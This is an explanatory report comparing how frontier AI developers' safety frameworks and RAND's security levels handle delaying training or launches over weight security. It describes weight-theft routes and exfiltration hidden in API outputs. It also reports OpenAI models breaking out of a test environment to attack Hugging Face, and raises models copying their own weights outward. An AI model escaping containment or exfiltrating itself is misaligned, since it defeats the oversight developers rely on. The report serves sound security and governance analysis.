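# When frontier AI developers have delayed training or launches for security

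## What does it mean for an AI developer to wait for security?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out the protections a developer must have in place when a model has certain dangerous abilities. Several have also said at some point that they would hold a model back if they could not secure it. Until August 2026, no developer was publicly known to have paused training for this reason. That changed with the partial pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, but those were mainly about models acting outside their test environments, and much less about outsiders breaking in to steal something. People use the word "security" for both problems.

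### What a thief gets

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large collection of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the model does better at its task. The weights are therefore the product of everything the developer spends on data, computing power and research.

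That is why *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on defending the weights. RAND cites training costs of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost, and to run a stolen copy needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to produce answers. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The figures are from 2024 and the models are long out of date, but the main problem is still that using a stolen model costs far less than making one.

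A stolen copy of a model lacks some of the developer's safeguards, and the thief can remove the others. Some safeguards run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that read prompts and answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A thief with the weights can run the model without the classifiers and without anyone monitoring the account. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, but Özcan and colleagues note that anyone who holds the weights can change the model's behaviour at little cost by training it further. They are writing about models whose weights are published deliberately, but the procedure is the same for a stolen copy.

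The developer also cannot get the weights back. Özcan and colleagues say that openly released models come with "no undo button", since people can copy and share the files indefinitely. A spy agency might limit the spread of a stolen model by keeping it to itself, but the developer still could not delete it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

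Time does help the defender somewhat. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that if a theft takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the end. The size of frontier models also helps, because they take up terabytes. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so a transfer of that size stands out and security staff can block it.

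### Where the weights are before launch

A model's weights exist long before any customer uses it. They are there from the first day of pretraining, when the model starts learning to predict text from a very large dataset, and developers save copies throughout the run so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy their work. These copies gain value as training proceeds, from little at the start to nearly that of the finished model in the last week. RAND lists 38 ways an attacker might go after weights, including unpatched software, bribery, armed break-ins and less secure copies held elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025 on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected the weights to move back inside the data centres.

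Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, often with tools and the ability to run code, and earns a reward for success. The machines that hold the weights must now constantly exchange data with environments that run code the model has written. RAND lists code execution triggered by a prompt among the AI-specific routes to weight theft. RL also gives the model itself a chance to act on other systems, which is a separate danger from theft.

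Then the developer's own staff start to use the model, often well before the public does, which gives more people and internal systems access to it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A theft may also matter most during internal use. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on a developer close to automating AI research entirely. They expect such a developer to get more and more of a model's value from using it in-house rather than selling access. Such a model could be a target for a long time even if the developer never launched it.

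Outside partners, such as government institutes, specialist evaluators and a few trusted customers, may test the model next. Partners who only send requests through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model, never hold the weights. But if a partner runs the model on its own machines, the developer depends on that partner's security as well as its own to protect the weights. RAND treats this on-premises use as one of five environments to protect, along with training, research, internal use and the public API.

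Launching a model gives attackers another way to steal its weights. A public service has to send out large amounts of data every day, often hundreds of gigabytes. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, study an attacker who has taken over a server and hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. Their example model is one terabyte. They aim to detect the hidden data well enough that the theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

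A security condition that applies only at launch therefore doesn't cover training or internal use. Postponing a launch keeps public traffic away from the model, but the weights stay on the same clusters, with the same staff and suppliers around them. Even stopping a training run leaves the last saved copy on disk, though it keeps the model from becoming a more valuable target while the developer improves its defences.

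### RAND's five security levels

Whether a developer is secure depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep from its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research ideas, reprints the attacker definitions in full. The resources in the table are upper bounds for a single operation.

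| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with real access and far less money |
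| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources |

Each security level requires much more than the one before. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice done thoroughly, and it does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and software interfaces that let staff work with the weights without being able to copy them easily. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone at the critical points and wants limits built into hardware. At SL5, weights not being used to serve users are kept on a network with no outside connection.

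RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker its level is meant to stop, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" its attacker. RAND also says that its lists of measures are not a complete standard. Its experts agreed far less about the top levels than the bottom ones. A few thought the SL3 measures would protect against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states.

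In 2024, RAND wrote of the top security level, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Some of the measures it requires did not exist yet, and RAND expected that developers would need help from the national security community to put all of them in place. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, the report's first author, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states.

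Work since then has changed the position a little. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security engineers from the developers, published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft describes a network for developing, training and internally using models, with no connection to any outside network. Each enclave holding the weights would be in a single building with a physical limit on outgoing data, and larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted storage media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites might not be feasible under these restrictions. One workaround they suggest, but call speculative, is RL training in which the sites synchronise once a day by physical delivery.

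RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that developers could already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. These facilities would need limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The report does not cover training. The unqualified "not possible" of 2024 therefore no longer holds for every use of a model, but it has not been overturned for the period before launch.

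Common standards for the lower levels are also unfinished. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), listed talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on the SL5 work in the agenda for a July workshop. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST study of threats and security gaps, came out as a first draft that same month, with comments open until late September. A developer that promises to wait for SL3 might face months of hard but familiar work, while one that promises not to train until it reaches SL5 could wait years.

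### Three things developers call security

Weight security means keeping outsiders and insiders from stealing a model's weights, and the RAND levels measure it. For example, Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights.

Containment means keeping a model from accessing systems outside its intended environment, for instance by testing it on machines that cannot reach the internet. It can fail without anyone stealing anything. On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that the models had broken out of a testing environment.

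Misuse safeguards, such as Anthropic's weapons classifiers, stop users from getting dangerous help from a released model. They matter most at launch, when outsiders get access, and delaying a launch to finish them can make sense even if the weights are already well protected.

Progress on one of these does not make up for a gap in another. A thief who has the weights does not need to get past a classifier, and a model may break out of its test environment without moving its weights. The one real overlap is that a model might try to copy its own weights to an outside machine, which would be both a containment failure and a weight theft. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat. They say defences against hostile states would cover much of it, though their draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

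### The forms a delay can take

A developer that decides to wait has several options, and they differ in cost and in what they protect.

- It can stop a training run that is under way. Expensive chips may sit idle, or the developer may give them other work.
- It can postpone a run that has not started, so that the more capable weights do not yet exist.
- It can postpone a launch while training and internal use carry on.
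- It can choose a restricted release, limiting the launch to selected users or withholding some of the model's abilities.
- It can move staff from other work to security. This may slow a model down with no announced stop at all.

Some of these are easier for outsiders to see than others. Customers notice a restricted release at once, but a company can pause and resume a training run without anyone outside knowing unless it tells them. A postponed run or a change in staffing is even harder to spot. A lack of public cases is therefore weaker evidence that developers have not delayed training than that they have not delayed launches.

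The word "pause" can also cover very different events. It means stopping some named training, testing or internal use for any length of time, which could be all of a company's training or one type of RL task for an afternoon. Judging a reported delay takes four facts: what stopped, for how long, who decided, and whether the stated reason was weight security, containment or misuse safeguards. Who decided matters because a developer keeping its own promise is different from one obeying a government. Outsiders can usually establish only the stated reason, and a developer that is short of computing power or unhappy with a model's quality may have more than one motive for waiting.

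## What did developers promise to do if security fell behind?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each written down what they would do if a model became dangerous before they could protect it. All three tie capability thresholds to required protections, but their promises about stopping differ. Anthropic at first promised to pause training until its security caught up. OpenAI's rule to halt development applies only at the higher of its two thresholds. Google recommends a security level for each threshold but allows itself to satisfy its policy in other ways.

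### Anthropic's first policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Anthropic classed Claude 2 as ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities. An ASL-3 model would either substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

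Each level came with deployment measures, for using a model, and "containment measures", for having one. The term "containment" is confusing today, because most of what Anthropic promised under it was protection of the weights against theft. Anthropic also mentioned the risk of a model escaping during internal use, but it focused on theft because it thought an ASL-3 model would probably fail to get past even simple security.

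Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could scale faster than it could follow the matching safety procedures. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

Anthropic promised to reach its ASL-3 security goal before training an ASL-3 model, well before launching one. The goal was that attackers without state-level resources would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and that states would be unable to steal them "without significant expense". Anthropic drew up the measures with the researchers who wrote RAND's report on securing weights, which had not yet been published. It would keep sensitive weights in central, restricted storage, and staff would work with them through managed interfaces instead of downloading them.

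A promise to stop training at a threshold only works if someone tests the model during the run. Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective compute (which counts better methods as well as more hardware) grew fourfold, including mid-run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It also set the tests to trigger early, leaving a buffer of about six times in effective compute before the real danger level. Because the buffer is larger than the fourfold growth between tests, a model that just missed the trigger at one test would still be below the danger level at the next.

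If a test triggered and the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and work out whether the test had been too cautious. Then it would do one of three things:

- If the test was too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay stopped until the security measures were in place.
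- If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once. Senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would then decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be hard to meet and thought they might start to matter within a year or two.

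Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. It ruled out competitors' worse behavior as an excuse, writing in a footnote on how to measure risk that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The company could still rewrite the policy, but its board had to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company.

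### What Anthropic had changed by March 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect in October 2024, and version 2.1 (2025) followed on 31 March 2025. Anthropic retained the promise to hold back training but changed nearly all of the surrounding terms.

The new ASL-3 Security Standard covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. This scope is fairly close to RAND's SL3.

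Anthropic called this a clarification, but the standard no longer includes the 2023 aim of making theft expensive for states. Anthropic said it left out the strongest attackers because further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not help them do much more harm. That is reasonable for a spy agency that uses the model itself, but it doesn't address one that steals the weights and passes them to someone less capable.

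The thresholds changed too. Under version 2.1, a model requires ASL-3 security if it can give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Each of these abilities also has a higher threshold, for which Anthropic expected to need at least ASL-4 security, a standard it had not yet defined in detail. Cyberattacks have no threshold. Anthropic put them on a list of abilities to keep assessing, partly because the same skills might help defenders.

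Anthropic also wrote more specific rules for a model that needs ASL-3 security before the company can provide it:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, may approve interim measures that give the same assurance but are quicker to set up. Anthropic's example is moving the weights to a single-purpose, isolated network.
2. If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic will delete the weights. It expected this to be rare.
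3. Meanwhile, it will not train other models that are as capable or more so. If a model in pretraining catches up with the one that needs protection, Anthropic will pause the run until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place and is sufficient for the new model.

The third rule is the clearest commitment in any of these policies to pause training over weight security. According to a footnote, meeting the security standard is enough to continue training, even if the safeguards against misuse are unfinished. But the rule is less demanding than the 2023 version, because Anthropic can keep the model that triggered it as long as it finds adequate temporary storage for the weights.

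Anthropic loosened its testing. It dropped the sixfold buffer, saying the science was too immature to justify a precise figure. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent rounds had left teams too little time to improve the tests.

The clause on competitors did the opposite of the 2023 footnote. If another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections, and this poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It argued that it would then add little to the risk. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and to press the US government to regulate. A company that believes its rivals are careless could use this clause fairly soon.

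Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, the month the company first activated ASL-3. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in Version 3.0 (2026), which followed in February 2026.

### OpenAI's rule to halt at Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out three months after Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, both before and after safeguards. It would launch a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating was high or below. If a model's rating before safeguards reached high, or looked likely to, OpenAI would harden its systems against theft.

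One of the two hypothetical scenarios in OpenAI's 2023 framework is close to what happened in 2026. In it, staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model in training will reach the "critical" risk level for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training until it has safeguards that would lower the rating to "high", and adds security against every attacker who would have a new reason to steal the weights. A forecast alone could therefore stop a training run under the framework, although OpenAI called pausing a last resort.

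Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has only two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI applies these thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

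In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

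OpenAI requires security controls during development for any model that reaches its High capability level. If the model reaches High in weapons or cyber capabilities, OpenAI also requires misuse safeguards before launch. For self-improvement, it requires only the security controls. Continuing to train a High model with inadequate security would break OpenAI's rule, but the rule doesn't explicitly require the company to stop training or specify any other consequence.

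At the Critical level, the instruction in all three areas is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strongest stop rule in any of the current texts, but it has gaps.

Under a literal reading of "specified", the halt ends once OpenAI has written down what protection would be good enough, even if it hasn't built it. But OpenAI's framework also requires sufficient safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so the sensible reading is that OpenAI must stop, write the standard, and meet it before continuing. The 2023 version was clearer because it barred training from continuing until the safeguards were in place.

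OpenAI also never defined "further development". The term could cover only the Critical model or its successors too, and it could include or exclude training that makes the model safer. The 2023 framework expressly allowed safety work to continue. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the halt was partly a placeholder to keep the company from going ahead without rules.

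OpenAI's framework had been in place for about sixteen months when, in August 2026, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI was by then preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

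### What OpenAI's security controls consist of

OpenAI describes the security it requires at High in Appendix C.3 of the framework. There are six groups of practices:

- **Threat modelling:** OpenAI keeps an up-to-date account of who might attack, from inside or outside, and by what route.
- **Defence in depth:** it uses several overlapping barriers, including physical security, separated networks and encryption.
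- **Access management:** staff get only the access their job needs, and they log in with multi-factor authentication from managed devices.
- **Secure development and supply chain:** several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure, and OpenAI vets its suppliers.
- **Operations:** staff are on call around the clock, and testers regularly try to break in.
- **Auditing:** outside auditors check the controls, and OpenAI publishes summaries.

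These are sensible practices, and OpenAI links them to recognised standards such as ISO 27001 and the US government's NIST SP 800-53. But OpenAI doesn't say which attackers they should defeat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, approves of the general direction but objects that "it's impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". It also finds too little that would hold OpenAI to account.

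The first objection is right, at least for anyone trying to compare developers. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI logs every access to its weights, but an outsider still wouldn't know whether an attacker that SL3 is meant to stop could get them anyway. On accountability, OpenAI promises independent audits but decides how much of the findings to publish.

OpenAI's marginal risk clause lets it adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. This is stricter than Anthropic's 2025 clause, which applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold and didn't require Anthropic to stay more protective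 than the rival.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. A safety committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. So the person who ordered a halt to development under the Critical rule would normally also be responsible for the company's commercial success.

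### Google's recommended levels

Google DeepMind first published its safety framework in May 2024, followed by version 2.0 in February 2025 and version 3.0 that September. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) defined its main thresholds, called critical capability levels, more precisely and began to describe how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, adds a lower set of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe, and stronger security for three of the critical capability levels.

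Google is the only one of the three to use RAND's levels directly, though it adopts their goals and not RAND's detailed lists of measures. It also defines its own level, "Security Level 2+", which adds to RAND's SL2 protection against insiders and against well-resourced outside groups without state backing. The extra measures might include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, and exercises that imitate advanced attackers.

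| Threshold | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but the people the model would help most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation make costlier security hard to justify |
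| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | 2+ | The harm builds more slowly and society can defend itself |
| Substantially accelerating AI research | 3 | A thief could use the model to reach more powerful ones |
| Fully automating AI research teams at Google | 4 | A thief could quickly reach far more dangerous abilities |

Google's reasoning on weapons has the same weakness as Anthropic's reasoning on states. Google assumes that whoever steals the weights will also use them. But a skilled group could steal and publish them, and Google names a leak as one of the dangers.

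These security levels are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google says they will do little good if others ignore them. For its own models, Google allows "further development or deployment" of a model that has reached one of the main thresholds only if the model has the recommended level of security or Google otherwise judges its security to be adequate. This condition therefore applies during training as well as at launch, whereas safeguards against misuse matter only for launches outside the company.

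The alternative test makes this condition much weaker. As an example of adequate security, Google gives existing protections that "match or exceed" those on other models with similar capabilities or risks. Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the dangers. Neither route requires it to reach the recommended level.

There is an argument for judging a developer's security against its peers'. If an equally capable model is less protected elsewhere, a thief will probably go after that one instead, and Google gains little by spending more. But if every developer reasoned like this, each could point to the others, and all of them could stay below the level that Google thinks the field needs. Outsiders would also find the comparison hard to check, since developers publish little about how well they protect their weights. Google's standard is looser than OpenAI's,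 because Google only has to match its peers, while OpenAI has to be more protective than the rival it points to.

Google doesn't say who decides, referring only to "the appropriate governance function". Before a model's first outside launch, Google must fully assess whether it has reached a threshold. Google also tests earlier checkpoints and sets alerts a little below each threshold. But if the full assessment comes after most of the training is over, a condition on further development has little effect on that model.

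### The conditions side by side

| Policy | Trigger | Security required | Training or launch? | Who decides | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 (2023) | Tests show a model at or near ASL-3 | Unlikely that non-state attackers succeed; significant expense for states | Both; training pauses | Company leadership; the board approves changes to the policy | Extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
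| RSP 2.1 (2025) | Weapons or AI research threshold; none for cyber | Covers criminals, most insiders and untargeted state attacks | Both; pretraining of equal or stronger models pauses | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Equivalent interim measures; a competitor without equivalent protections |
| Preparedness Framework v2, High | Model significantly increases an existing risk | Appendix C.3; no attacker named | Security applies during development; no explicit halt | Chief executive; the board can reverse | A competitor without comparable safeguards |
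| Preparedness Framework v2, Critical | Model creates a new kind of threat | None specified yet | Development halts | Chief executive; the board can reverse | A competitor without comparable safeguards |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (2026) | Critical capability level | 2+, 3 or 4, depending on the threshold | Both further development and launch | Unnamed internal body | Security that matches comparable models; benefits of publishing the weights |

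The 2023 RSP is the strictest of these commitments on weight theft. In it, Anthropic named the attackers to defend against, required the security to be in place before training, and refused to take competitors into account. OpenAI's Critical rule is just as firm about stopping, but it applies only to far more dangerous models.

### Containment in the same policies

The pauses of summer 2026 were mainly about containment, and the policies have much less to offer there.

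In 2023, Anthropic promised to log and monitor all internal use of ASL-3 models, including RL training, and to watch for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. This monitoring would help staff notice an escape, but Anthropic didn't say that training must stop if the test environment was too weak.

OpenAI lists sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running a model) and limits on internet access among its safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It warned that a model able to get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. When a model reaches the High capability level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards of this kind before large-scale internal deployment. This requirement may not cover reinforcement learning, because a training run is not clearly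 a deployment.

Google has a threshold for models that are good enough at stealth, and aware enough of their situation, that they might seriously undermine human control. Once a model reaches it, Google assesses the risk and adds safeguards for launches and high-risk internal uses, but says it does not require these steps for further development.

None of the three developers had a rule specifically for stopping RL training because a model might escape its test environment. OpenAI's Critical rule comes closest, but it depends on how capable the model is, not on whether the sandbox works. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed the containment of models during research as a separate stage, ahead of internal deployment and launch.

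### An imagined model with weak security

Suppose a developer is partway through training when tests show that its model can break into reasonably well-defended company networks from start to finish without help. The developer has no insider-risk team and gives the weights ordinary professional protection, roughly RAND's SL2. One engineer with the right login could copy the weights alone. What would the developer have to do?

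**Under RSP 1.0,** the developer would have to stop training. Anthropic counted cyberattacks as catastrophic misuse, so a model this capable could well qualify as ASL-3, and without insider controls the ASL-3 security measures would not be ready. If the model was only close to the threshold, training could resume once those measures were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, the developer would have to lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

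Under RSP 2.1, the cyber result alone would require only further assessment, though it might have an indirect effect. Anthropic treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a checkpoint, and aimed to be at or close to ASL-3 security by then. A strong hacking model would very likely pass that checkpoint, but missing the security goal would not force a pause. If the same model had crossed the weapons threshold, Anthropic would have needed an interim measure of equal strength for the existing weights, and would have had to pause pretraining of any model that matched this one's capabilities.

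Under OpenAI's version 2, the model would be rated High. The developer would need to bring its access controls up to the Appendix C.3 standard while development continued. It would also need safeguards against misuse before launch and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The Safety Advisory Group could recommend a pause, which the chief executive could accept or refuse. Development would have to halt only if the model improved enough to reach Critical, and good weight security would not prevent that halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard.

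Under Google's version 3.1, the model would probably reach the cyber threshold, and its security would fall short of 2+ because of the insider problem. The developer could fix this problem, which might take months, or carry on if it concluded that other companies with similar models protected their weights no better. If it had not fixed the problem and could not show this, it would have no basis for calling the risk acceptable, and further development would have to wait.

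With the same model and security weakness, a developer would stop under the oldest policy but could probably continue under each of the later ones. The result would be different for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic's 2025 policy and Google's 2026 policy call for stronger security for such a model because a thief could use the stolen weights to build something more dangerous.

### What the law adds

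Anthropic and OpenAI first made these promises voluntarily in 2023. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now cover some of the same issues. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. The EU Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its obligations under the EU's AI Act. Neither requires developers to reach a particular RAND level before training.

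That leaves a lot to what each company chooses to write. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety and security framework under the EU Code. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The new document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including single incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It divides cyber capabilities into three tiers, and the top two repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. But it contains no instruction to halt development at the top tier. OpenAI instead promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. It also says it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable,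 which implies some limit on development but is much vaguer than an instruction to halt.

In the security section, OpenAI lists encryption of the weights, approval by more than one person, staff screening and outside testing. It also says that models run in sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted by default. This is a containment measure, though OpenAI lists it under insider threats. As in Appendix C.3, OpenAI doesn't say which attackers these measures should stop.

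A regulator would find the halt rule hard to enforce because it is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, rather than in the framework OpenAI named for legal compliance. OpenAI says the two documents jointly describe what it does, so a regulator could still argue that the company had misdescribed its practices. That would be harder than showing that it had broken a rule in the compliance framework. Security failures would be easier to act on. If OpenAI let a single employee copy unreleased weights without approval, for example, it would be departing from the compliance framework itself.

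The law also lets developers revise security promises they no longer want to keep. OpenAI says it will publish material changes to the document, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. It takes significant updates to a committee of its parent foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance with the EU Code. If it finds that it has departed from its commitments under the Code, it will draw up a plan to correct this. Anthropic's 2025 policy was a little stricter on timing, requiring the company to publish changes before they took effect.

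## Did Anthropic delay Claude Opus 4 to meet its security standard?

No public evidence shows that Anthropic delayed Claude Opus 4 to meet its security standard. Anthropic launched the model on 22 May 2025 and announced the same day that it had activated ASL-3, its stronger standard for weight security and misuse safeguards. In its system card and its report on the activation, Anthropic does not mention moving the launch date or stopping a training run. It had begun preparing for ASL-3 months earlier, but eight days before the launch it shortened the list of attackers its security had to stop. At least one critic suspected that it could not have met the old standard in time.

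### Why Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold to stay under the weaker ASL-2 protections. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

In its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 protections either, and it called activating them precautionary and provisional. That description fits the evidence but makes the step sound more optional than it was, because Anthropic had to apply the stronger protections to any model for which it could not rule out those risks.

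The doubt was mainly about biological weapons. Anthropic designed most of its tests to rule the danger out, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score doesn't prove that the model could help someone build a weapon. In the test closest to real misuse, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, wrote the marking scheme and graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%.

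| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the control group | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons knowledge, questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

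Opus 4 was within the acceptable range on the planning trial alone. But the groups were small, and both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio between them could be as low as about 1.3, which is clearly acceptable, or more than 6, which is clearly dangerous. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Every participant made critical mistakes, which offered some reassurance. Anthropic also regards a written plan as a much weaker test than a real attempt, which takes materials, persistence and practical skill.

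The virology tasks were more worrying. They required an AI agent to work through a long process that included designing laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one of the two. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and reported substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process. They also found errors that would have stopped many attackers. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them.

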